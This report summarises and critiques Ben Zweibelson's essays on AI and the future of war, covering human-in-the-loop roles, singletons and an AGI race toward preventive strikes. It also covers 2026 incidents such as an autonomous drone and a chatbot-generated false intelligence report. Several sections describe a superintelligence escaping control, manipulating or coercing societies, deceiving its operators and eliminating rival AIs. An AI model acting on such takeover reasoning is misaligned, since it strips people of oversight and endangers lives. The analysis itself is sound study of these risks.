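# Ben Zweibelson on AI, posthuman warfare and the concept of war

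## The author, the essays and the view of war they oppose

Ben Zweibelson is an American military theorist and retired US Army infantry officer who writes about the long-term future of war. Between 2023 and 2026, Marine Corps University Press published four long essays in which he argues that artificial intelligence (AI) and the technological enhancement of human beings could end ordinary people's role in war. People would first stop fighting, then stop making the decisions, and in the end might not understand, or even notice, the wars around them. This report calls war in which unmodified humans neither fight nor decide "posthuman warfare", though Zweibelson mostly uses the terms "transhuman" and "Supra sapien". The essays are speculative theory with no experiments, and every date they give for a future development is a forecast.

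### The four essays and their author

The first two essays appeared together in the spring 2023 issue of the *Journal of Advanced Military Studies*. In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson argues that a superintelligent AI that controls all of a society's decisions could either end war among humans or start a catastrophic war. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, he argues that faster and smarter machines will push people out of the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting in battle. That title comes from Elon Musk's remark that human speech will sound like slow whale sounds to a computer.

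The other two essays appeared in *Expeditions with MCUP*. *War Becoming Phantasmal* (Zweibelson, 2024), published on 13 May 2024, argues that some future conflicts may lie wholly beyond human awareness. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), published on 12 February 2026, argues that AI will surpass human ability within a decade or less, and that strategists need a new theory of war, "techno-eschatology", to prepare for it. Zweibelson's sense of urgency grew a good deal in three years, from calling his scenarios "far, far-off into the future if they ever manifest" in the first of the four essays to naming 2027–30 as the most volatile and crucial window in the fourth.

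Zweibelson published a book, *Reconceptualizing War*, with the British publisher Helion in 2025, between the third and fourth essays. It sorts rival theories of war by the basic assumptions their holders share and builds on the work of Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician and conflict theorist who divided thinking about war into three incompatible philosophies. In the 2026 essay, Zweibelson draws on the book for his account of mainstream Western military thought and for the idea of a final war.

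Marine Corps University Press in Quantico, Virginia, publishes both outlets. The *Journal of Advanced Military Studies* appears in numbered issues, while *Expeditions with MCUP* publishes articles individually online. The essays have abstracts and long endnotes, as scholarly articles usually do, and are not military doctrine. According to a disclaimer under the 2024 essay, the views are the author's alone and do not necessarily reflect those of the university, the Marine Corps, the Department of the Navy or the US government.

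Zweibelson enlisted as an infantryman in 1994 and served 22 years, with several combat deployments to Iraq and Afghanistan, before retiring as a field-grade officer. He then spent more than six years as a contractor teaching "design" for US Special Operations Command. Author notes from 2023 and 2024 list him as director of the Strategic Innovation Group at US Space Command, the later one as of May 2024. He holds a doctorate in conflict philosophy and a bachelor's degree in fine arts. Two of his earlier books, *Understanding the Military Design Movement* and *Beyond the Pale*, both published in 2023, are about how armed forces make decisions.

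Military design thinking asks officers to examine how they have framed a problem before they plan a solution. Its advocates draw on systems theory, sociology and the design professions, and they doubt that a staff can set a goal in advance and work backwards from it when the conflict keeps changing. Zweibelson has taught the subject at war colleges in the United States, Canada and Australia, and he says it often causes disagreement with students and faculty. This background helps explain why his essays on AI and warfare discuss at length how military staffs think.

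### The accepted view

Western officers commonly learn that war has a fixed nature and a changing character. Its nature is what all wars share, usually defined as organised violence between human groups for political purposes. Its character is everything that varies, such as weapons, tactics, geography and culture. On this view, the machine gun, the atomic bomb and the drone each changed war's character but not its nature, and AI will do the same.

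The political part of this doctrine comes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer who wrote *On War* after the Napoleonic Wars and described war as a continuation of politics. As Zweibelson reads him, states compete endlessly, war between them is as natural as peace, and an army's task in war is to break the enemy's will by destroying its forces in battle.

The doctrine also treats weapons as means to ends that people choose. Military planners settle the goal, then the method, then the resources, a sequence they call "ends, ways and means." Zweibelson concedes that nuclear weapons strained this scheme. Following the US Navy strategist Henry Eccles, he observes that nuclear-armed states came to accept defeats in limited wars rather than risk a nuclear exchange. Rapoport thought the bomb had entirely invalidated Clausewitz's logic, since neither side could win. But the bomb was still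 a tool that could not choose a different purpose for itself, and Zweibelson rests much of his case on the claim that an AI surpassing human abilities could.

### What "Newtonian" means

Zweibelson calls the accepted view "Newtonian", a term he takes from the organisation theorist Haridimos Tsoukas. For Tsoukas, a Newtonian thinker builds an idealised model, like a body moving in a frictionless vacuum, and uses it to approximate the messy behaviour of real things. The method assumes that the objects under study behave so as to optimise certain variables, and that an observer can separate cause-and-effect relations from the particular history in which they arose and then predict with them.

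According to Zweibelson, this style entered military thought with Sébastien de Vauban, the French engineer who reduced siege warfare to geometry, and with Antoine-Henri Jomini, who looked for general principles behind Napoleon's victories. After the First World War the British writer J. F. C. Fuller wanted to collect facts about war, sort them and extract laws. Armies still use the term "centres of gravity", which comes from physics, without applying any of the physics. They also divide war into tactical, operational and strategic levels, each nested in the one above, and assume that success at one level adds up to success at the next.

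His objection rests on complexity science, which studies emergence, the behaviour that arises when the parts of a system interact and that nobody could deduce from the parts alone. One of his examples is the time zone, which nobody needed until steam power made it necessary. He also cites the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that even if scientists can reduce everything to simple laws, they cannot rebuild the world from those laws, because new properties appear at each larger scale. If war works like that, planners who reason backwards from a chosen end state will keep missing what matters.

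Some of the evidence for this charge is thin. Zweibelson points out that two core US Army manuals, together more than 680 pages long, never use the word "emergence", but the idea could still appear in them under another name, and he admits that doctrine writers might protest. The Newtonian label fits Jomini and Vauban well, but not Clausewitz. Zweibelson himself quotes a late note in which Clausewitz doubted that anyone could build a scientific theory of war, since it "deals with matters that no permanent law can provide for". He still classes Clausewitz as Newtonian because Clausewitz treated war as an activity of states, with an enduring nature and human commanders.

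A larger gap is that complexity science counts against mechanical planning but does not by itself show that war lacks a fixed nature. Zweibelson needs a separate premise for that claim. An officer could agree that war is unpredictable, throw out every checklist in the manuals, and still believe that war is always violent, political and human.

### War as a human invention

Zweibelson's premise is that people invented war. He defines war as the socially constructed human activity of organised violence, and warfare as the way a society wages it, according to its own beliefs about what war is. Most writers use the two words interchangeably. He dates the capacity for war to a "cognitive revolution" more than 30,000 years ago, when humans began to think and speak about things that do not physically exist. Humans used the same capacity to create religion, law and politics.

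Zweibelson calls war socially constructed, but he accepts that bullets hit bodies and bombs destroy buildings. He argues, following the philosopher John Searle, that physical events alone do not make a war. A social fact, unlike a mountain, depends partly on people's attitude towards it. Searle imagined a Paris cocktail party that got so out of hand that it killed more people than the Battle of Austerlitz, and argued that it would still be a cocktail party. The sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann make the related claim that a social order exists only as long as people keep producing it.

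Zweibelson uses money to show what happens when people stop sharing a belief. Visitors to the Yap Islands in Micronesia can see huge carved stones that once served as currency, and soldiers who entered Iraq in 2003 came across dinars bearing Saddam Hussein's face. In both cases, he writes, the object survives but has lost its value because the shared belief behind it has gone. The Yap example is shaky, because he writes of an abandoned island when people live on Yap and still recognise who owns which stone. The dinars are a better example, since a new government soon replaced them.

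Applied to war, the argument is that war exists because people share a concept of it. Concepts of war have differed widely. Clausewitz put the destruction of the enemy's army first, while Mao Zedong put the education of the population first, propaganda second and fighting last. A mind unlike ours might therefore form a concept of war that we could not follow, or discard the concept, and war as we know it could end the way a currency does.

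Zweibelson calls this a minority position, and it has two weaknesses. The first is the claim that only humans wage war. He knows that chimpanzees attack one another and that ants fight in organised masses, but he excludes both because animals do not form the idea of war or devise strategies, which settles the matter by definition. Anyone who defines war by what the combatants do, rather than by what they think they are doing, will count some animal conflicts as war. The second is the inference that war has no fixed nature because humans constructed it. Chess is a human invention too, and it still has rules that make it chess. A defender of the traditional doctrine can grant that people invented war and reply that it will have the features Clausewitz described for as long as people wage it. If one accepts that war is a human construct, it follows only that nothing in physics or biology guarantees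 that war must stay as it is.

### From gods to generals to machines

Zweibelson builds on this premise with a three-stage history of who people believe controls war. For most of recorded history, he argues, people believed that gods, spirits or fate decided the outcome, and rulers consulted oracles and astrologers before a campaign. Over roughly the last five centuries, beginning in Europe, people came to believe that humans control war. They held generals and statesmen responsible for victory and defeat, and Clausewitz's generation saw a monarch as representing the nation rather than God. In the third stage, control passes from humans to machines or enhanced beings that humans have created. The change from the first stage to the second took about five hundred years. In 2024 he forecast that the next would come within the twenty-first century and might take only a few decades.

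The scheme is useful mainly as a reminder that the idea that humans command war is recent in many places, and that people who lived without this idea did not find its absence strange. It is very broad as history, and Zweibelson does not keep to it. Elsewhere in the same essay, he writes that ancient Greek and Chinese theories of war, like all later ones, placed human decision-makers "clearly in control of war".

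The first and third stages are also less alike than they seem. Ancient commanders believed that gods decided their battles, but unless the gods were real, humans were making the decisions. In the third stage machines really would make them. The second transition would therefore change who makes the decisions, whereas the first changed what people believed, so the first is little evidence about whether the second will happen.

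### The possible successors

Zweibelson has two kinds of successor in mind, artificial minds and altered humans. His account of artificial minds starts with narrow AI, which matches or beats the best human at a set task but fails when the task changes. His example is Watson, the IBM system that beat the best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and would have needed reprogramming if the producers had changed a rule. The large language models that have spread since fit this description less well, because a single model can write code, answer legal questions and analyse images. General AI, also called AGI or strong AI, equals or exceeds people across the full range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

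The philosopher Nick Bostrom, on whom all four essays draw, defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. In 2023 Zweibelson distinguished general AI from superintelligence and treated general AI as a likely step towards it. In 2026 he opens by equating the two, but later in the essay he again describes a gap between them, of perhaps less than a year. The distinction matters because a machine that performs as well as a good general poses a different problem from one that no general can understand.

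The other successor is a modified human. Transhumanism is the idea that people can use technology to escape the limits of biological evolution, and a transhuman entity is a person taken beyond the ordinary human range by genetic changes, brain implants or networking. Zweibelson coined "supra sapien" for a modified human so far ahead in intelligence that it may no longer belong to our species. The singularity, an idea he credits to the mathematician Vernor Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, is the point at which such change outpaces unmodified people. He uses the word both for enhanced humans who leap to a new form of existence and for machines that teach and improve themselves. He distinguishes it from the singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A society of enhanced people who still disagreed with one another might have passed through a singularity,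 but it would have no singleton.

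## How people lose their place in military decisions

*Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* describes, stage by stage, how such successors would push ordinary people aside. The essay takes its title from Musk's remark about whale sounds, which was about speed. Zweibelson supports the remark with a thought experiment from Bostrom, who imagined a copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times the speed of the original, the copy could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a day. An officer who tried to advise such a mind during a battle would sound as slow to it as a whale.

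### Four positions around the loop

When a person and a machine share the loop of sensing, deciding and acting, the person can have several roles, and the argument depends on four of them. The example of defending a base against rockets shows how these roles differ. Zweibelson uses it only for a person on the loop, but it extends easily to the other three.

With a person in the loop, the machine takes no consequential action without that person's approval. For example, radar picks up a rocket, a computer works out where it will land, and an operator decides whether to fire. Zweibelson considered this the most common arrangement in 2023, and the most popular for ethical and legal reasons.

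A person on the loop supervises while the machine acts. For example, a defence system shoots at anything that looks like an incoming rocket, but pauses for a human decision if it detects something as large as an aircraft. Some missile defences already worked roughly this way when Zweibelson wrote.

Zweibelson uses "behind the loop" instead of the usual "out of the loop" or "off the loop". The system now decides about the aircraft too, because a swarm of drones or a hypersonic missile leaves no time to ask the operator, who learns afterwards what the system did.

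People under the loop live with decisions that a system makes. Rocket defence has become a small part of that system, which also decides whether to hold the base, whom to treat as an enemy and whether to fight at all.

Zweibelson describes a gradual slide from one position to the next, but only the last step, going under the loop, changes who defines the task. An operator who goes from in the loop to behind it loses the power to approve each shot, but the task of stopping rockets stays as people defined it. His account of the behind-the-loop position blurs this distinction because he ties full autonomy to general AI, then illustrates it with Twitter's filters, which removed spam from more than 500 million tweets a day without human approval. He also sets autonomous weapons apart from "dumb" devices such as airbags, though an interceptor that fires at every rocket-shaped radar signal is arguably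 more like an airbag than a military commander.

### Enhanced humans and general AI

Ordinary people could lose their place in military decisions because enhanced people outperform them. Zweibelson takes three hypothetical methods of enhancement from Bostrom. Geneticists might use stem cells to select embryos repeatedly, fitting ten or more generations of selection into a few years, although this would be slow to produce soldiers because the children would still have to grow up. Surgeons might connect brains directly to computers. Or a network might join many people and AI systems into a group that thinks together without waiting for its slowest member, like the Borg in *Star Trek*. The result would be the supra sapien, who would outperform an unmodified opponent on every battlefield measure.

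Zweibelson largely leaves aside the ethics of enhancing soldiers. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter published by the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, Filler points out that critics already doubt whether soldiers can freely consent to enhancement inside a hierarchy. He adds that treatments suppressing fear, hesitation or remorse might improve a soldier's performance while weakening the faculties that restrain people from committing atrocities.

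The other way people could lose their place is through general AI, which Zweibelson expects to far exceed human ability and escape human control. It would then persuade or force societies to accept it as a singleton, a single agent that makes all important decisions, including those about defence.

On both routes, he writes, the new entity becomes the entire loop. The earlier positions all assume that the machine supplies speed and the person supplies judgement and authority. An entity that is faster and has better judgement can sense, decide and act alone, leaving no place for ordinary people except beneath it. Moderately enhanced soldiers differ because they would still work alongside machines and could still die in battle. Zweibelson expects such hybrid teams to be the trend in the coming decades. He allows that enhanced people might keep AI under control, so enhancement could preserve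 human command, though ordinary people would no longer hold it.

### The grid of understanding and consent

Zweibelson also sorts people by whether they understand their relationship with the machines and whether they accept it. "Witting" people understand how they and an AI together produce a decision. "Unwitting" people cannot follow the process, because the AI is too fast, too intelligent or doing too many things at once. Either kind may be willing or unwilling to accept the relationship, which gives a grid of four groups. He then draws three movements across the grid and suggests dates for them.

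| Approximate dates | Movement |
|---|---|
| 2030 to 2050–70 | People still understand the machines. Military success makes them more willing to use AI, while an enemy's success or a sense of danger makes them less willing. |
| 2040–80 | Willing people gradually stop understanding what the machines are doing. |
| 2075–2100 | Unmodified people no longer understand. They live under the protection of a superior entity, or under its oppression. |

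The dates rest on surveys of AI specialists that Bostrom reports in his book *Superintelligence*. The median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075, and Zweibelson's two later periods begin at about those dates. But the respondents were forecasting what machines could do, not whether armies would hand decisions to them or how soon officers would lose track of them.

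Zweibelson's confidence also wavers. He writes that the only uncertainty may be "not if but when", and then that the worst outcome could be half a century or several centuries away. In his 2026 essay, he moves general AI forward to within a decade, which would shorten the timeline of the whole grid.

### The speed argument

Zweibelson does not set out his case in steps, but it comes down to this:

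1. Combat is becoming too fast and too complex for human thought.
2. A side that keeps people deciding will lose to a side that does not.
3. Rival states will therefore push their own people out of the loop, whatever their ethical objections.
4. So people will stop deciding in war.

The claim about tempo is true of some military tasks. In 1958 the United States launched SAGE, a computer network that processed radar reports, because jet bombers had become too fast for staff to handle unaided. Soviet ballistic missiles had made it obsolete by the time it was complete in 1963. Yet people kept the final decision about nuclear war throughout, as Zweibelson acknowledges.

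His account of the fall of Kabul in 2021 also weakens his argument. The Taliban spent years winning over Afghan security personnel through phone calls, text messages and personal contact, and resistance collapsed faster than Western advisers with far better technology had expected. He suggests that an AI might court millions of people at once, but that advantage would come from scale and have little to do with quick reactions. He also concedes that most of warfare requires general intelligence, which narrow AI lacks.

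The claim that slower decision-makers lose is strongest for tasks like interception, where a late decision is useless. In other tasks, a fast decision helps only if it is good enough. A side with better technology can also lose to a larger force. Zweibelson notes that at Isandlwana in 1879, 25,000 Zulu warriors armed largely with spears defeated 1,800 British and colonial troops with rifles and artillery, at a heavy cost in lives.

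Ferguson (2025), in *Ghost in the Machine*, uses military history to make the opposing case, which centres on the number of people that wars require. He begins with Thucydides, whose Athenian envoys named fear, honour and interest as the motives for their empire. He argues that when technological equals fight for survival, each side responds to the other's escalation with its own until only large numbers of people can decide the outcome. Eisenhower built up nuclear weapons to offset Soviet manpower, but they neither deterred small wars nor offered a way to end them. Ferguson also collects forecasts of robot armies, including a British analyst's prediction in 2017 that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. In 2024 the US military still had about 1.28 million people on active duty.

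Ferguson's cases are good evidence that soldiers will remain on the battlefield, but weaker evidence about who will make the decisions, since an army could need a million soldiers and still let a machine choose where to send them. The cases are also all wars that humans ran, and Zweibelson's main point is that such precedents may stop applying. One of Ferguson's arguments does bear on command, however. He expects killing humans to remain the objective even in "smart wars", because human suffering has the greatest effect on political will, and political will gives the machines their purpose.

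Rival states can start a race merely by believing that speed wins. Filler describes this belief among US planners, who see China trying to make decisions faster than humans can react and fear that hesitation could become a liability. He warns that armies may then field systems before anyone understands their limits. Still, a state can want faster weapons and leave the final decision to people, and a machine's misjudgment can lose a war just as slowness can. Zweibelson reports fierce resistance in military culture to handing significant decisions to machines. He also notes that many countries able to pursue nuclear weapons chose not to, although he doubts that bans on technology work.

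### Acting without supervision and choosing the aims

Even if every premise of the speed argument holds, speed alone could move people behind the loop but not under it, as Zweibelson concludes. A rocket can reach a base in seconds, which is a good reason to let a machine fire without asking. But nobody has to decide in seconds what the base is for or what the war should achieve.

Zweibelson argues that governments will either hand over the choice of aims in war, because a machine makes better strategy than any general, or lose it to a machine with aims of its own. He thinks a superior AI could win authority "by reason, force, or manipulation", and that people might keep the most catastrophic decisions only until an adversary signals that it has handed its own to such an AI. This argument depends on how capable and how controllable general AI turns out to be, and evidence about hypersonic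 missiles does not bear on either.

Filler explains how commanders could hand over the decision to fire while still setting the aims. A commander who authorises a system to attack certain categories of target within set limits delegates the execution but remains responsible. He compares this with a naval captain, who answers for a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. The telegraph, the radio and the intercontinental missile had already forced commanders to grant authority in advance, so he places human judgement in the rules and limits people set before the fighting starts.

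He therefore regards speculation about superintelligent machines turning on their creators as a distraction. He thinks the nearer danger is that commanders will use a machine's output as a "moral car wash", an excuse to treat violence as technically authorised rather than as their own choice. Filler and Ferguson hold these positions independently and are not replying to Zweibelson.

Filler's scheme works only if commanders can reasonably foresee what a system will do. He accepts this and says no one can ethically or legally use a system that people cannot reliably understand in the setting where it operates. His rule would forbid the kind of AI Zweibelson imagines, but it cannot guarantee that armies will obey it. Filler also describes how machines could influence aims that people still formally choose. If a system predicts an enemy attack with high confidence, leaders may feel that the technology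 compels them to strike first.

### Military AI in 2026

On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and hit a wall. The wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the remains of this and other drones and concluded that Russia was letting AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays an August *New York Times* report. Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that they found an Nvidia computer module with readable object-recognition software. Ruberry (2026) noted in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Nvidia does not sell the module in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets.

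The conclusion comes from one side in the war, though software recovered from wreckage is firmer evidence than a guess from a drone's flight path. If it is right, people were behind the loop for the last stage of the attack, although they had launched the drone and written the code that defined what it looked for. It is also unclear whether the pilot was removed for speed, since the target was a petrol station, which doesn't move. A drone that needs no radio link can keep flying when the enemy jams the signal, and Ferguson notes that the Russian manufacturer Kalashnikov unveiled a supposedly jam-proof autonomous attack drone in January 2024.

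That spring, during the war with Iran, US forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese ship because a false intelligence report said it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The near miss involved no autonomous weapon. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed sources. Other outlets' accounts repeat CNN's, so they add no independent confirmation.

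*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how a Special Operations Command analyst queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked into the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

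People were in the loop throughout this episode and had enough time to check and catch the error. For a while, however, they did not know that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. On Zweibelson's grid, that makes them willing and unwitting, more than a decade before the date he gives for that shift and without any superintelligence. The episode supports the argument about speed less than it supports the warning from Filler, who likens trusting an algorithm without question to ordering fire on the basis of an unverified report.

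Some evidence suggests that such lapses are habitual. Defense One (2026) described Wharton research, published in January, in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". US policy encourages wider use. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force, with AI support from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". Officials say the country must not fall behind in case it has to fight China, according to a CNN text reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials are already acting on this premise about rivalry, which Zweibelson shares.

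Reporters have disagreed about AI's part in a much deadlier case, the US missile strike that killed more than 150 people at an Iranian elementary school on the first day of the war. *'Almost Started a War'* (Novak, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that analysts relied too heavily on Maven, a Palantir system that fuses dozens of data inputs. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed people rather than AI. The accounts are compatible, since relying too heavily on a tool is a human failure. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, has predicted that algorithms will compete against each other in war within 20 years. But he also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's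 *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

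## One superintelligence in charge, and the race to build it

Military AI in 2026 suggests targets, drafts reports or steers a drone on the last stretch of its flight. Zweibelson is more concerned with the singleton, a machine he imagines running an entire society, including its wars. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a single decision-making agency at the top that can, at a minimum, prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

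### Two versions of the singleton

Bostrom's definition leaves open who holds this authority. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligence or a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. It could contain many people with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does. If it were a superintelligent machine, it might be almost undetectable in daily life. All singletons could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent states may be unable to solve. Bostrom thinks life from Earth will probably form a singleton eventually.

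Zweibelson uses "singleton" more narrowly than Bostrom. He usually means a superintelligent AI, and he requires it to make every significant decision. If people could still turn society in a direction the AI had not chosen, he would not call the AI a singleton, so Bostrom's world republic would hardly count. He also writes about singletons that belong to individual countries and fight one another. That is impossible under Bostrom's definition, because two singletons can coexist only if they are too far apart to affect each other. Zweibelson's "rival singletons" are really superintelligences competing to become the singleton.

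Science fiction often confuses a singleton with other ideas. The singularity is an event, and many competing powers could remain after it. A network of enhanced people is not a singleton as long as its members decide for themselves, although Zweibelson allows in a note that a network designed to act as one enterprise could be. He excludes the Borg of *Star Trek* because human heroes keep outwitting them, and nobody could outwit a superintelligence. Autonomous weapons are also different from a singleton, since they can kill without governing anything. Robots that kept fighting under an order to accomplish the mission at any cost could exterminate humanity without coming close to superintelligence.

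### The paradox and the outcomes

Zweibelson sometimes uses "singleton paradox" to mean only that the same invention could bring either world peace or a catastrophic war. His more important claim is that whoever builds a singleton can neither predict nor understand what it does next. People would want it because it thinks better than they do, but for the same reason they could not check its thinking. This is a real problem, though more a dilemma than a logical paradox. The singleton might keep the goals its programmers gave it or replace them with its own, and its makers might not be able to tell which.

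He doubts that safeguards would help, because designers build their own assumptions and mistakes into a technology, and a cleverer mind could exploit them. He also argues that no prison designed by a lesser intelligence could hold a greater one. Ordinary prisons do hold inmates who are cleverer than their guards, largely by using walls and locks, so his argument depends on the gap in intelligence being enormous.

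Peace is the best of the outcomes he lists. A benevolent singleton could settle every dispute people now fight over, and war would become a dead concept, like a lost language. The singleton might look after all of humanity or only the population its makers specified.

Humans could go extinct if the singleton decided that people were competing with it for resources, or if people used nuclear or biological weapons to stop it and destroyed themselves. A war between the superintelligences of two countries would be a fight for total control, and the people on both sides would probably have no say in it.

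In the last main outcome, people live in a protected "zoo" whose bars they cannot see. Zweibelson compares them to ants in a museum, which have no way of knowing they are not in the wild. People might believe they still control their weapons when the launch keys no longer work. The singleton might even let them keep fighting limited wars under rules they never discover.

No observation people could make would count against the zoo idea, so a government can do little with it. It also overlaps with the unobtrusive singleton that Bostrom describes as a possible source of security. Whether such an arrangement is light government or captivity depends on the machine's goals and on whether people could change the arrangement if they discovered it.

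### The argument for striking first

The danger could begin before a superintelligence exists. In the 2026 essay, Zweibelson estimates that an AI might go from AGI to superintelligence in less than a year by improving itself. The first superintelligence would see a second as a threat and suppress it. If an AGI arose in Berkeley in 2028 and recognised that another was about to appear in Beijing, he writes, it would move to eliminate the rival "at all costs". A country that came second could therefore never catch up. Its last chance to stop the leader would be the short period before the leader could use its new system, and it might use nuclear weapons to do so. He concludes that AGI may be the only emerging threat that some states could see as justifying a nuclear first strike.

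Zweibelson thinks the habits of nuclear deterrence would not contain this danger. An AGI might choose its own goals, which a nuclear bomb never does, and the leaders who control nuclear weapons share a human outlook on life even if they hate one another. An AGI could also turn on its operators in ways they could not detect. The closest nuclear parallel he finds is a country putting nuclear weapons into low orbit. That country could destroy everyone's satellites, and a rival could not restore the balance by putting up its own weapons.

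This contrast is sound, but it explains only why people might lose control of an AGI after building it. The first strike would come earlier, while people still made every decision, and they would launch it for the traditional reason for preventive war, which is that the enemy will be stronger later.

The claim that the first superintelligence would crush its rivals is also hard to reconcile with the paradox. Zweibelson calls such a mind unfathomable and faults science fiction for giving it human motives, yet he forecasts how it would treat Beijing. The best reply is that a mind's behaviour can be predictable in outline even if its reasoning is not. A beginner cannot follow a chess engine's moves but can predict that it will win. Similarly, one might predict that a superintelligence would suppress its rivals, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and nobody in the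 way. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND that Zweibelson uses heavily, cites theoretical results suggesting that many kinds of autonomous agent would seek power.

That reply supports a tendency to remove threats, but not a war "at all costs". In one of RAND's eight scenarios, the "AGI Coup", the machines coordinate and take power together. Bostrom says only that an agency with a decisive technological lead *could* stop others from catching up.

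Zweibelson also cites RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing" scenario, in which China sees the American lead growing and feels it must take radical action. But Pavel and colleagues chose their scenarios for potential impact, not probability, and assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world. The scenario shows what a preventive attack might look like, but it is not evidence that one is likely.

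Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the variables that make such an attack more or less likely. According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI, the paper finds that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. A RAND summary reposted as UNDEF's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* adds that uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking a great risk against a danger they cannot yet measure.

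Zweibelson writes to convince military leaders that AGI will be decisive, which is awkward because the more leaders believe this, the more reason they have to attack a country about to build it. He could fairly answer that leaders who had never thought about AGI might panic when it arrived.

Fear of an attack might also restrain the leader. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the think tank IAPS, divides the argument for "mutual assured AI malfunction" into three premises. These are that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, that China therefore sabotages the project or threatens to, and that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. The first two premises are close to Zweibelson's, but he does not consider the third. Sarah Kreps, by contrast, argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial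 General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development of AGI could make the strategic balance more stable.

All these arguments are easier to make if everyone can see who is about to win. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment. A government that could not tell when its rival was about to succeed would not know when to strike, though it might also strike in response to a false alarm.

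### From "decades away" to 2027–30

In 2023 Zweibelson treated all this as remote. Following Bostrom, he gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 90 per cent chance by 2100, and he called much of the panic about robot overlords irrational. By 2026 he was calling 2027–30 the decisive window. He wrote that most people alive would see the transformation even if the estimates were wrong by a decade or two.

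His basic picture of the singleton hardly changed in those three years. He had watched language models improve quickly, and he had new sources. These included Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* called for a government AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who thinks powerful AI could fit a century of discovery into a decade or less. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. Zweibelson quotes them insisting that nobody knows in what year a company will build a superhuman AI researcher, which is hard to reconcile with a four-year window.

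He sorts opinion about AI into three "tribes", under labels he means to be provocative:

- **Boomers** think that AI will reach some limit and remain a tool under human control.
- **Doomers** expect AGI to destroy or enslave humanity, or expect an authoritarian state to get it first and use it against everyone else.
- **Groomers** think that nobody can stop AGI but that careful preparation could make it enormously beneficial. He puts Amodei here.

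The doomer category combines fear of superintelligence with fear of China, and Zweibelson has both. Fear of superintelligence is a reason to stop every country from building it, including one's own, but fear of China is a reason to build it quickly.

To show how strong the boomers used to be, he writes that 41 per cent of experts in a 2014 survey answered "never" when asked when AI would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The figure appears in the paper he cites, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), but it comes from a 2006 poll at a Dartmouth College conference, where 50 of 123 people chose that answer.

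In their own survey, from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and received 170 responses. Only 4.1 per cent said that the chance of this would never reach 50 per cent, and 16.5 per cent said that it would never reach 90 per cent. Doing most jobs is an easier standard than simulating all of human intelligence, and 72 of the responses came from people who had attended conferences on AGI. Even so, the survey is little evidence that outright denial was common among experts in 2014.

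Zweibelson also writes that one in three experts in the survey believed in an outcome that harms or eliminates humanity. But Müller and Bostrom asked each person to divide 100 per cent of probability among five outcomes, and respondents gave an average of 31 per cent to "bad" and "extremely bad" together. Everyone could have been moderately worried, or a third could have been certain of disaster, so we can't infer from the average how many respondents expected such an outcome. The average for "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe, was 18 per cent overall and 8 per cent among the most-cited AI researchers.

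Zweibelson's one checkable sign that AGI is near is an AI independently producing a doctoral dissertation that competes with human ones. He argues that AGI will then follow quickly, because a thousand copies of that AI could each write another dissertation and use the new knowledge to improve the system. In February 2026 he wrote that no AI could yet produce such a dissertation.

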